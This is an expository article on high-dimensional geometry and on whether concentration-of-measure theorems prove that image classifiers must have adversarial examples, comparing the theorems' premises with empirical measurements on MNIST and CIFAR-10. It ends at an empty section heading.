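# Which high-dimensional geometry arguments constrain neural networks and which mislead

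## What happens to distance, angle and volume in high dimensions?

High-dimensional geometry deals with distances, angles and volumes in spaces with hundreds, thousands or millions of coordinates. Neural networks operate in such spaces. A network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The last layer gives an answer, such as the name of the object in a photograph. Training adjusts the weights until the answers fit a set of examples. The input is a point in one high-dimensional space, the numbers inside a layer (its activations) form a point in another, and the full list of weights is a point in a third, which can have billions of coordinates.

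Some researchers have used high-dimensional geometry to argue that no image classifier can resist small malicious changes to its input, and others to argue that a network must be enormous to resist them. Researchers have also argued that a single layer has room for exponentially many concepts, and that the volume of the different solutions determines which one training finds. All of these arguments start from a few counterintuitive facts about high-dimensional space. These facts are theorems, but whether they imply anything about a trained network depends on the argument's other assumptions.

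### Volume and distance

If a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions shrinks to radius 1 − ε, each of the d directions shrinks by the same factor, so the smaller ball has (1 − ε)^d of the original volume. In three dimensions, a ball with 99% of the radius keeps 97% of the volume. In 1,000 dimensions it keeps 0.004%, so 99.996% of the original volume lies within 1% of the radius from the surface. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) compares this to peeling an orange and removing nearly all the fruit with even a very thin peel. Most of the volume lies in a shell whose thickness is of order 1/d. When d is large, a shell 3/d thick holds about 95% of it. The effect doesn't depend on the ball being round, and Wegner (2021) does the same calculation for a cube in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*.

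Lengths and distances also concentrate near fixed values in high dimensions. A Gaussian point has d coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared length is a sum of d terms that average 1 each, so its length is close to √d. The distance between two such points is close to √(2d). Wegner simulated 100 points at a time in 10,000 dimensions and found an average distance of 141.50, against a predicted 141.42, with a variance of about 1. Almost every pair is about equally far apart, which is a problem for methods that rely on nearest neighbours.

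Software usually scales pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, which makes each image a point in the unit hypercube. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 such values, so its cube has d = 3,072 dimensions. The cube has volume 1 whatever d is, but its longest diagonal is √d, here 55.4. Each coordinate of a uniformly random point has variance 1/12, so the squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 per coordinate, and their distance is about √(3,072/6) = 22.6. A random point lies about 16 from the centre, compared with 0.5 for the middle of a face and 27.7 for a corner. *Mathematics of Data Science* places most of the volume in the corners, by which it means everything far from the centre. This is consistent with Wegner's calculation that small cubes at the corners hold almost none of the volume.

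| Dimensions | Share of a ball's volume deeper than 1% of the radius | Standard deviation of the cosine between random directions | Typical distance between random points in the unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.032 | 12.9 |
| 3,072 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.018 | 22.6 |
| 12,288 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴ | 0.009 | 45.3 |

### Angles

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If we rotate the space so that one direction points along the first coordinate axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and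 standard deviation 1/√d. In 3 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.58, and almost any angle is common. In 12,288 dimensions, the number of coordinates of a 64 by 64 colour image, it is 0.009, or about half a degree from perpendicular.

Random directions in high dimensions are extremely unlikely to be far from perpendicular. *Mathematics of Data Science* shows that when the dimension d is large, the chance of a cosine larger than √(ρ/d) in absolute value is at most about e^(−ρ/3). For a cosine of 0.1 in 12,288 dimensions, ρ is 123 and the chance is below two in a billion billion. If 60,000 points are drawn uniformly from a ball in 3,072 dimensions, it is very likely that all of them lie within 0.8% of the radius from the surface and that none of the 1.8 billion pairs has a cosine much above 0.16. Because large cosines are so rare, a space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions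 than it has dimensions.

### Concentration of measure

The distance of 22.6 between random points of the cube builds up over 3,072 dimensions. Along any single direction, a random point's position has a standard deviation of only 0.29, regardless of the direction or the number of dimensions. So if a flat cut divides the cube in half, most points lie within a fraction of a unit of the cut.

Concentration of measure extends this from flat cuts to sets of any shape. It is the fact that, under many high-dimensional distributions, almost every point lies close to any set that holds half the probability. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the standard definition of the concentration function:

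α(ε) = sup { 1 − μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ 1/2 }

Here μ is the probability distribution, A is any set with at least half the probability, and A_ε is the set of points within distance ε of A. So α(ε) is the largest share of probability that can lie farther than ε from such a set A.

An isoperimetric inequality identifies the set that grows most slowly when expanded, so proofs can cover every set of the same size without checking each one. It is related to the old result that a sphere encloses a given volume with the least surface. On the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, the slowest-growing set that covers half the surface is a half sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) quotes a bound by which, in 3,072 dimensions, expanding the half sphere by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) takes it from half the surface to more than 98%. In three dimensions, the same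 expansion takes it to 52%. For Gaussian points, the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains this result in plain terms.

The cube has no such tidy extremal shape, and Shafahi and colleagues reach it by a detour. Take a Gaussian point and replace each coordinate by the share of the bell curve that lies below it. The result is a uniformly random point of the cube. Because the bell curve is nowhere higher than 1/√(2π), this step shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5, and the Gaussian inequality carries over with ε stretched by that factor. It follows that the points farther than ε from any half-volume set occupy at most exp(−πε²) of the cube. At ε = 1 that is about 4%, and the exact Gaussian tail in the proof brings it down to 0.6%. (Some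 of the formulas that Shafahi and colleagues print have 2π in the exponent; Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct this to π.)

This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical distance between two points grows with it. In a three-dimensional cube, ε = 1 is more than the typical distance, and the bound is nearly useless. In 3,072 dimensions, ε = 1 is less than a twentieth of the typical distance there, and a change of length 1 spread evenly over all coordinates alters each by 0.018, or fewer than 5 of the 255 steps of a standard pixel. The theorems about the inevitability of adversarial examples are based on this difference.

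Concentration can be stated equivalently in terms of functions. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit change of its input. Let A be the set of points where a function with Lipschitz constant L is at or below its median. A holds at least half the probability, and within ε of A the function exceeds the median by at most Lε. Larger values occur only at points farther than ε from A, and concentration makes such points rare. *Intrinsic dimension of a dataset* gives both definitions of the concentration function. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, derives the version for the sphere, where the probability that such a function differs from its average by more than t falls exponentially in n(t/L)², with n the dimension.

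*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) turns this behaviour into a condition on data called isoperimetry. A distribution in d dimensions satisfies it with constant c if every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). The formula assumes data scaled to about one unit overall. With d = 3,072 and both c and L equal to 1, the probability of a difference of 0.1 or more is below one in two million. Suitably scaled Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes meet the condition, as do distributions on some curved surfaces.

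### From geometry to data and networks

When these formulas are applied to data, it matters whether d is the ambient or the intrinsic dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates used to write each point, which is 3,072 for a 32 by 32 colour image. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block quadruples the ambient dimension but doesn't change the intrinsic dimension. Photographs of one cup on a turntable, all in the same light, vary in a single way, so they trace a curve through the space of all images, however many pixels the camera has. Many researchers suppose that natural images likewise lie on or near a curved surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

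An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer. In Shafahi and colleagues' formal definition, a point of class c has an ε-adversarial example if the classifier assigns a different class to some point within distance ε of it. The choice of distance matters because a change of Euclidean length 1 can be an invisible 0.018 on every coordinate, or it can take one coordinate from 0 to 1.

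A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, which is the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are active at strength 1, reading either one gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. For two random directions in 12,288 dimensions, the error would typically be 0.009.

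### Three kinds of premise

Geometric arguments about networks use dimension counts, assumptions about how the data is distributed, and assumptions that training picks a typical point in some space, and each of these needs a different check.

Limits that come from counting dimensions hold for any data. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a linear layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 100 must give some different inputs the same output. The first limit may not matter if a network needs only *nearly* perpendicular directions. Levine notes that the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. The argument for the second limit assumes that the step is linear, and the limit matters in practice only if the inputs that share an output occur. Both limits restrict what a network could do, but finding out what a trained network does requires examining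 it.

Moving from volume to probability requires assumptions about the data. The 4% in the cube is a share of volume, and images need not spread evenly through the cube. To account for this, Shafahi and colleagues multiply the volume by the maximum density of a class of images, where an even spread has density 1. If a class fills only 4% of the cube, its maximum density is at least 25 and the product is at least 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, since the whole class could lie in the exceptional region. Whether the bound is useful therefore depends on how much volume a class occupies and how that volume changes as the ambient dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call a distribution localized if almost all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the ambient dimension.

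This is hard to measure because a sample with fewer points than coordinates always lies in a flat slice of zero volume, and a 96 by 96 colour image has 27,648 coordinates. Arguments from isoperimetry also depend on which dimension goes in the formula. Bubeck and Sellke point out that on surfaces with enough positive curvature, the intrinsic dimension is the right one. The value of ε should be compared with the distances between real images, because the figure of 22.6 is for random noise.

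Some geometry arguments assume that the outcome of training is like a random draw. If training chose feature directions at random, they would be nearly perpendicular. If it chose among all the weight settings that fit the examples in proportion to their volume, it would usually find the kind of solution with the most volume. But gradient descent, the standard training procedure, starts at a random point and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce error. Levine treats it as an open question whether a theory based on such volumes predicts where it ends up. Anyone making this kind of argument has to specify the space and the probability distribution on it, because a nonlinear change of coordinates, such as describing each weight by its cube, can change which region is larger. They can then compare trained networks with random draws, for example by testing whether the cosines between features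 in d dimensions have a spread of 1/√d, or whether training finds each solution as often as its volume predicts.

Some arguments need more than one kind of premise. Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound on the size of robust models depends on a count of adjustable weights and on the assumption that the data satisfy isoperimetry. The proof would fail for data without that property, even if the count were correct.

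## Does concentration of measure prove that adversarial examples are inevitable?

By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and others had broken most of them soon after publication. This led Shafahi and colleagues to ask whether a good defence could exist at all. They and several other groups answered with theorems based on concentration of measure. The theorems cover every classifier that meets a few mild conditions, whatever its design or training, because they rely mainly on assumptions about the inputs. They differ in those assumptions and in their definitions of an adversarial example.

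### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, spread evenly over each surface. The classifier has to decide which sphere a point is on. Checking whether the point is more than 1.15 from the centre solves the task perfectly.

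A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million fresh points without error. A search for errors then started from a random point and moved it in small steps that increased the network's loss. Each step ended by putting the point back on its own sphere, so the true answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on that sphere are about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The search found no errors when the same network was trained in fewer than 100 dimensions.

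Their theorem links the error rate to the average distance from the nearest error. Suppose a classifier gets a share q of the inner sphere wrong. The errors could lie anywhere, but by an isoperimetric inequality the arrangement that keeps them farthest from other points, on average, is a single round cap. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a share q of the surface therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹(1 − q) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds with probability q. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so the average distance to the cap is about the same:

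average distance to the nearest error ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n

For an error rate of 0.1%, a typical point in 500 dimensions is at most about Φ⁻¹(0.999)/√500 = 3.09/√500 ≈ 0.14 from an error. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the average point is about 1.5 along the surface from a cap that covers 0.1% of it.

Greater accuracy raises this limit very slowly. The average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million, and 0.41 at one in 10²⁰. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million weights. The distance was close to the theoretical limit wherever the error rate was high enough to measure.

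If the error rate is exactly zero, Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite and the limit disappears. This can happen in practice. One of the three designs sums the squares of its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. It makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, all 500 ended up in that range and the network had no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, most fell outside the range, and the network had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues mistakenly describe the spheres result as covering even an optimal classifier, but the geometry places errors near typical points only if the classifier makes errors.

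### Other distributions, for classifiers that make errors

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proved a similar result for any distribution with concentration of measure. The proof uses only the concentration function α, so it doesn't require identifying the shape that expands most slowly.

Let q again be the error rate, and choose a distance b large enough that α(b) is less than q. Suppose a set with at least half the probability lay farther than b from every error. Then all but a share α(b) of inputs would lie within b of that set. Errors make up more than that share, so at least one error would lie within b of the set, which is a contradiction. Therefore, more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Applying concentration again to these inputs shows that all but a share α(b₂) of all inputs lie within b + b₂ of an error.

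The distances are small in what mathematicians call a normal Lévy family, a sequence of spaces of growing dimension n in which α(b) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for fixed constants k₁ and k₂. There, an attacker can reach an error from all but a share γ of inputs with a change slightly larger than

(√ln(k₁/q) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n)

(The printed theorem puts both logarithms under one root, but the proof gives this sum.) For a fixed error rate, the distance shrinks like 1/√n. The distance still tends to zero if the error rate falls as the dimension grows, unless the error rate falls exponentially fast.

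Spheres, suitably scaled Gaussians and the unit cube are all normal Lévy families. So are lists of independent values, with distance measured by how many values differ. Mahloujifar and colleagues quote Talagrand's inequality for this last case. It implies that if the 3,072 values of a small colour image were independent and a classifier had a 1% error rate, changing at most 169 values would be enough to cause an error for 99% of inputs. But the values of neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied the inequality to training sets, whose examples usually are independent draws. They proved that an attacker who replaces on the order of √m of m training examples with other correctly labelled examples can make a learning algorithm fail on a chosen input, provided the algorithm already had some modest chance of failing on it.

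Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, put the condition on each class separately. The condition is another inequality of Talagrand's. It concerns the cost of turning a class's distribution μ into some other distribution ν:

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(ν‖μ))

W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn μ into ν, and KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν differs from μ. Let ν be the distribution of the class's misclassified inputs. If they make up a share q of the class, the relative entropy is ln(1/q), so the whole class can be moved onto its errors by an average distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/q)). With 1% errors, this is about 3σ. For a Gaussian class, σ is the largest standard deviation in any direction. If the class is equally wide in all of 3,072 directions, its points lie about 55σ from their centre, so 3σ is small by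 comparison. Once the permitted change exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/q)), accuracy under attack falls at least as fast as a bell curve.

Dohmatob recovers the spheres result in this way, along with versions of the theorems for cubes and for generated images. The bound again doesn't constrain a perfect classifier, since ln(1/q) is then infinite. Dohmatob also states that changing every coordinate by σ√(2 ln(1/q)/n), or 0.055σ in this example, is enough to reach an error. This can't be true for every classifier. Suppose the errors are the 1% of points whose first coordinate is more than 2.33σ above its mean. Changing each coordinate by 0.055σ raises the share of points that can reach an error to only about 1.2%. The bound on Euclidean distance doesn't have this problem.

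### The hypercube and perfect classifiers

In the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, inputs lie in the unit cube and the classifier labels every point in it. The theorem applies even if the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The proof has four steps.

1. Take a class c whose label covers at most half the volume of the cube. At most one class can break this condition.
2. The rest of the cube then has at least half the volume. By concentration in the cube, the points farther than ε from it fill a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
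3. These are exactly the points that the classifier labels c and that no change of length ε or less can move to another label. Every other point has the wrong label already or can be given one.
4. If the density of class c is nowhere higher than U, the share of the class that falls among these safe points is at most U times their volume.

So a random member of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

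1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

This is Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' corrected version. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1 and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of its members.

The guarantee depends heavily on U. At ε = 1 it becomes vacuous once U reaches about 145, and a class must be spread very evenly to stay below that. Suppose a class is uniform over a smaller box that covers a share s of the range of every coordinate, so that U = s^(−n). In 3,072 dimensions, U reaches 145 when s falls to 0.998. At ε = 10, U can be as large as 10¹³⁸, but s still can't fall below about 0.90, and a change of length 10 typically alters each value by 46 of the 255 pixel steps. For changes too small to see, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for classes that fill nearly the whole range of every pixel, with nearly independent values.

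The same formula shows how the probability changes with the dimension n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write ε² = nγ, where γ is the mean squared change per coordinate. If U stays bounded as n grows, the probability tends to 1 for any fixed γ, however small. If U grows like exp(λn), the bound gives this limit only when πγ is at least λ.

The guarantee also depends on how changes are measured. If an attacker may change at most k values, but by any amount, Shafahi and colleagues prove a bound of 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). If the attacker may change every value, but each only slightly, their guarantee is weak, and they give reasons to think no proof could improve it much. A classifier that uses only whether the first value exceeds 0.5 illustrates the problem, because tiny changes to the other 3,071 values have no effect on it.

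Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to attackers who want a particular wrong label. They assume that every label covers at least some volume V₀ that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. Expanding the target label's region by a little over √(ln(1/V₀)/π) makes it cover more than half the cube, by the same argument that Mahloujifar and colleagues used for errors. Expanding it by a further ε then reaches all but a share U·exp(−πε²) of the source class. With 1,000 labels of equal volume, the first expansion is about 1.48 in any number of dimensions. For a 32 by 32 colour image and ε = 1, the distance that suffices for a targeted attack is about 2.5 times the distance for an untargeted one. For a 400 by 400 image and the same change per pixel, ε is 12.5 and the targeted distance is only 12% longer.

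The paper defends the assumption about V₀ by arguing that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube. But accuracy depends only on the labels of inputs that actually occur, so if a class of images fills a tiny part of the cube, an accurate classifier could give it a tiny region.

### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the density bound by assuming a process that produces the images. It draws d hidden numbers from a standard Gaussian and passes them through a generator g, whose output changes by at most L per unit change of its input. If the classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, the share of images whose label can be altered by a change of length η or less is at least

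1 − √(π/2)·exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L this is 83%. The generator could also have produced the altered image, so the result doesn't depend on inputs far from the data.

If the images are scaled so that their average length is about √d and L is 1, a change of size 2L is about a fifth of that length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000. Here d is the number of hidden numbers, so it is closer to the intrinsic dimension than to the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree share many adversarial changes, which helps explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another.

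The bound can allow far more robustness than networks achieve. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a quarter of images must have an adversarial change of at most 10% of the image's length as a vector, but a change of 0.2% was enough to fool a network trained to resist attacks.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three definitions. Here f is the classifier's label, c is the true label, x is the original input and x′ is the changed input.

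| Definition | Condition | Can a perfect classifier have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the label of the changed input is wrong | No |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x): the classifier's label has changed | Yes, if the true label changes |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x): the new label differs from the original's true label | Yes, if the true label changes |

The three definitions are equivalent if the classifier labels x correctly and the change is too small to affect the true label. People usually assume both for photographs. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the first definition, Fawzi and colleagues the second, and Shafahi and colleagues the third.

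The last two definitions can count correct answers as failures. Suppose a point in the cube belongs to one class if its first coordinate exceeds 0.5 and to the other class otherwise, and a classifier applies this rule. Every point is within about 0.5 of the boundary, so every point has an adversarial example under both definitions. But the classifier never makes a mistake, because the changed points belong to the other class.

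The hypercube theorem is difficult to apply to photographs because it also applies to the true labelling, which divides up the cube with "not a photograph of anything" as one of the labels. If photographs of cats were spread evenly enough to meet the theorem's premises at ε = 1, nearly all of them would lie within distance 1 of something that is truly not a cat. In a 32 by 32 image, that is a typical change of fewer than 5 pixel steps per value, and people don't think such a small change can turn a cat into something else. Either people are wrong about this or the classes are not spread that evenly. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude from their own theorem that if human vision resists small changes, a smooth generator with very many hidden numbers can't correctly describe natural images.

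Theorems about existing errors avoid this difficulty because the classifier actually misclassifies the changed input. However, they can't rule out a classifier with no errors.

### What follows if the premises hold

If its premises hold, each theorem proves that most inputs have an adversarial example within the stated distance, no matter how the classifier is trained. Shafahi and colleagues point out that finding such an example could be computationally hard, so an attacker may still fail. They call the general question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

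| Setting | Premise about the data | Premise about the classifier | Distance that is enough for most inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | Even spread over a unit sphere in n dimensions | Error rate q above zero | About Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n on average |
| Normal Lévy family | α(b) at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) | Error rate above zero | Of order 1/√n for a fixed error rate |
| Talagrand's condition on each class | Inequality holds with constant σ | Error rate q above zero in the class | Somewhat more than σ√(2 ln(1/q)) |
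| Hypercube | Class density at most U | Labels every point; the class's label covers at most half the volume | Any ε that makes U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) small |
| Hypercube, chosen target | Class density at most U | Every label covers a volume of at least V₀ | An ε that makes U·exp(−πε²) small, plus about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) |
| Smooth generator | Gaussian hidden numbers; output changes by at most L per unit | No label covers more than half the probability | About 2L |

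For each theorem to apply to *small* changes, its distance in the last column must also be short compared with the distances between real inputs. This condition can fail even for a Gaussian class. If most of the variation is in one direction, such as overall brightness, σ is nearly as large as the spread of the whole class, and a change of 3σ would be larger than the difference between most pairs of images in it.

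## Do natural images meet the conditions of those theorems?

In the collections that researchers have tested, natural images mostly don't meet the theorems' conditions. A classifier's errors can lie where small changes to an image rarely reach them, and each class of images occupies so little of the unit cube that the hypercube theorem guarantees nothing about small changes. So these theorems don't explain why image classifiers are fragile, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did find that networks become easier to fool, by one measure, as images get larger.

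### Measuring concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated the concentration of real images with this function:

h(q, ε) = inf { μ(A_ε) : μ(A) ≥ q }

Here μ is the distribution of images, and A_ε is again the set A expanded by ε. If a classifier gets a share q of images wrong, at least a share h(q, ε) of images lie within ε of an error. So h(q, ε) is the lowest error rate under attack that is consistent with concentration for that classifier. The classifier would reach this minimum if its errors formed the set of share q that grows least when expanded by ε.

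Nobody knows μ for photographs or can search every possible set, so the researchers estimated h from a sample of images and searched only simple shapes. For an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to ε, the error region was everything outside a union of T boxes. For Euclidean changes, it was a union of T balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true h if T grows with the sample size and the sample contains at least T⁴ images. When they tried more flexible shapes, defined by a neural network, the results didn't generalize to new images.

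"Empirically Measuring Concentration" grouped the most densely packed images into clusters, put a box around each cluster and treated the rest of the space as the error region. It then tested the region on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.9% of the images expanded to contain 18.1% when every value could change by up to 8 of the 255 pixel steps. The paper also matched the region's size to the error rate, on unaltered images, of a leading network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to make the network fail. Concentration accounted for an error rate of about 29% under attack, but the network's was 53%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corresponding rates were 8.3% and 10.7%, so that network seemed close to its limit.

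Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) showed in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that the MNIST limit was much too pessimistic. They searched half-spaces, the slowest-growing sets for Gaussian data. If a half-space consists of the points where w·x + b ≤ 0, moving an outside point x into it requires changing some coordinate by at least (w·x + b)/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. A half-space therefore grows slowly when the images vary a lot along w relative to ‖w‖₁. The search started from the principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance.

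In one test on a 784-dimensional Gaussian, the exact answer was 84.13%, and the newer method gave 84.18%. The older method found no region that left any points out of reach.

| Images and largest change per value | Error region or classifier | Errors without attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 of the full range | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST, 0.3 of the full range | Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 1.25% | 1.75% |
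| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 5.22% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boxes, larger region | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Network with adversarial training | 12.70% | 52.96% |

A region can grow this slowly if, for example, it contains the errors of a classifier that is wrong on the brightest 5% of images and right on all others. Changing every pixel value by at most 8/255 changes an image's average brightness by at most 8/255, or 3% of its range, so only images already that close to the threshold can cross it. Few are that close, because photographs vary widely in brightness.

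Each region is an actual example, so apart from sampling error, the true h can't be higher than these figures, and a better search can only lower them. This is strong evidence that concentration doesn't force trained networks to have the error rates they do. It doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier whose only errors are in such a region.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argued that these regions are unrealistic. When the data are two Gaussian clusters, one per class, the slowest-growing error region is a half-space on the far side of one cluster. The points there are the easiest to classify, whereas real classifiers make their mistakes near the boundary between the classes. Zhang and Evans therefore required the error region to contain ambiguous images. They collected labels from many people and scored an image's ambiguity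 as one minus the share who chose the official label, plus the largest share who chose any other label. The score is 0 if everyone chose the official label and 1 if the most popular other label tied with it.

The images that the best robust networks got wrong had average scores of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all CIFAR-10 test images. With a minimum score of 0.17, the estimated limit on accuracy under attack fell from 90% to 82% for a classifier with an 8% error rate. The best network at the time reached 66%. A better search might again find a slower-growing region, so 82% is not a proven ceiling. Zhang and Evans searched unions of small cubes, and half-spaces had already outperformed box-shaped regions in the earlier tests, so part of the drop may come from the method. Even if the whole drop is real, ambiguous images account for only a third of the gap between 90% and 66%.

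### Small volume and separated classes

The estimates of h concern classifiers that make errors. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked which distributions allow a robust classifier at all. They assumed that inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions and that no change of length ε takes an input outside the ball. They proved that if some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under such changes, at least one class is localized, meaning that at least 1 − δ of the class lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε). Here C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class.

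For the proof, let A be the region that the classifier assigns to the class, and let S be the points of A from which no change of length ε leads out of A. For at least one class, S holds a share 1 − δ or more of the class. A ball of radius ε around any point of S fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volume of such thickened sets, then gives

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n)

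where B is the whole unit ball. Since A is part of B, the volume of S is at most (1 − ε)^n times that of A, which is less than exp(−nε) times that of A. Peeling the orange involves the same arithmetic.

This result depends largely on the assumption about the edge of the ball. If every input is at least ε from the edge, all the data already lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^n of the volume. Without this assumption, a robust classifier doesn't require localized data. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the part of the unit cube where the first coordinate is below 0.4, and another over the part where it is above 0.6. A classifier that checks whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 is robust to every change shorter than 0.1, yet each class fills 40% of the cube in any number of dimensions.

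Small volume isn't enough for robustness either, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore gave a sufficient condition that also requires the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share η of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then assign everything within ε of a class's set to that class, apart from any overlaps, and its error rate under attack is at most δ + η. This construction relies on the distance between the classes and doesn't use their volume.

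They illustrated this with two classes on a sphere. The first lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density rises so steeply towards P that every distance from 0 to 0.1 is equally likely. The second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The maximum density of the first class is infinite, so the sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee here. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes. In high dimensions, an attacker who can move each point by at most 0.01 can get only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second misclassified.

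Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the separation between classes in four image collections. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, every test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, while attacks in experiments usually change each pixel value by at most 0.031. For photographs of house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.110, and the usual attack size was the same. The researchers set aside a handful of training images that were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels.

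They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and resist every change smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class containing the nearest point. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its classification stays the same.

The theorem requires separation between all the images that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections. This difference is large in high dimensions. If we drew 50,000 points uniformly at random from a 3,072-dimensional unit cube and labelled them by coin flips, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in some coordinate. The points would pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10, although no classifier can predict coin flips. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't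 settle the question for the full distribution. *OCCAM* (2024) found similar gaps between the 200 classes of another image collection, but this evidence has the same limitation.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that classes can be well separated even when an image's nearest neighbour belongs to the wrong class. People still see a cat as a cat when each pixel changes by a few intensity levels, which is better evidence that the classes are separated.

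### How much of the cube do images fill?

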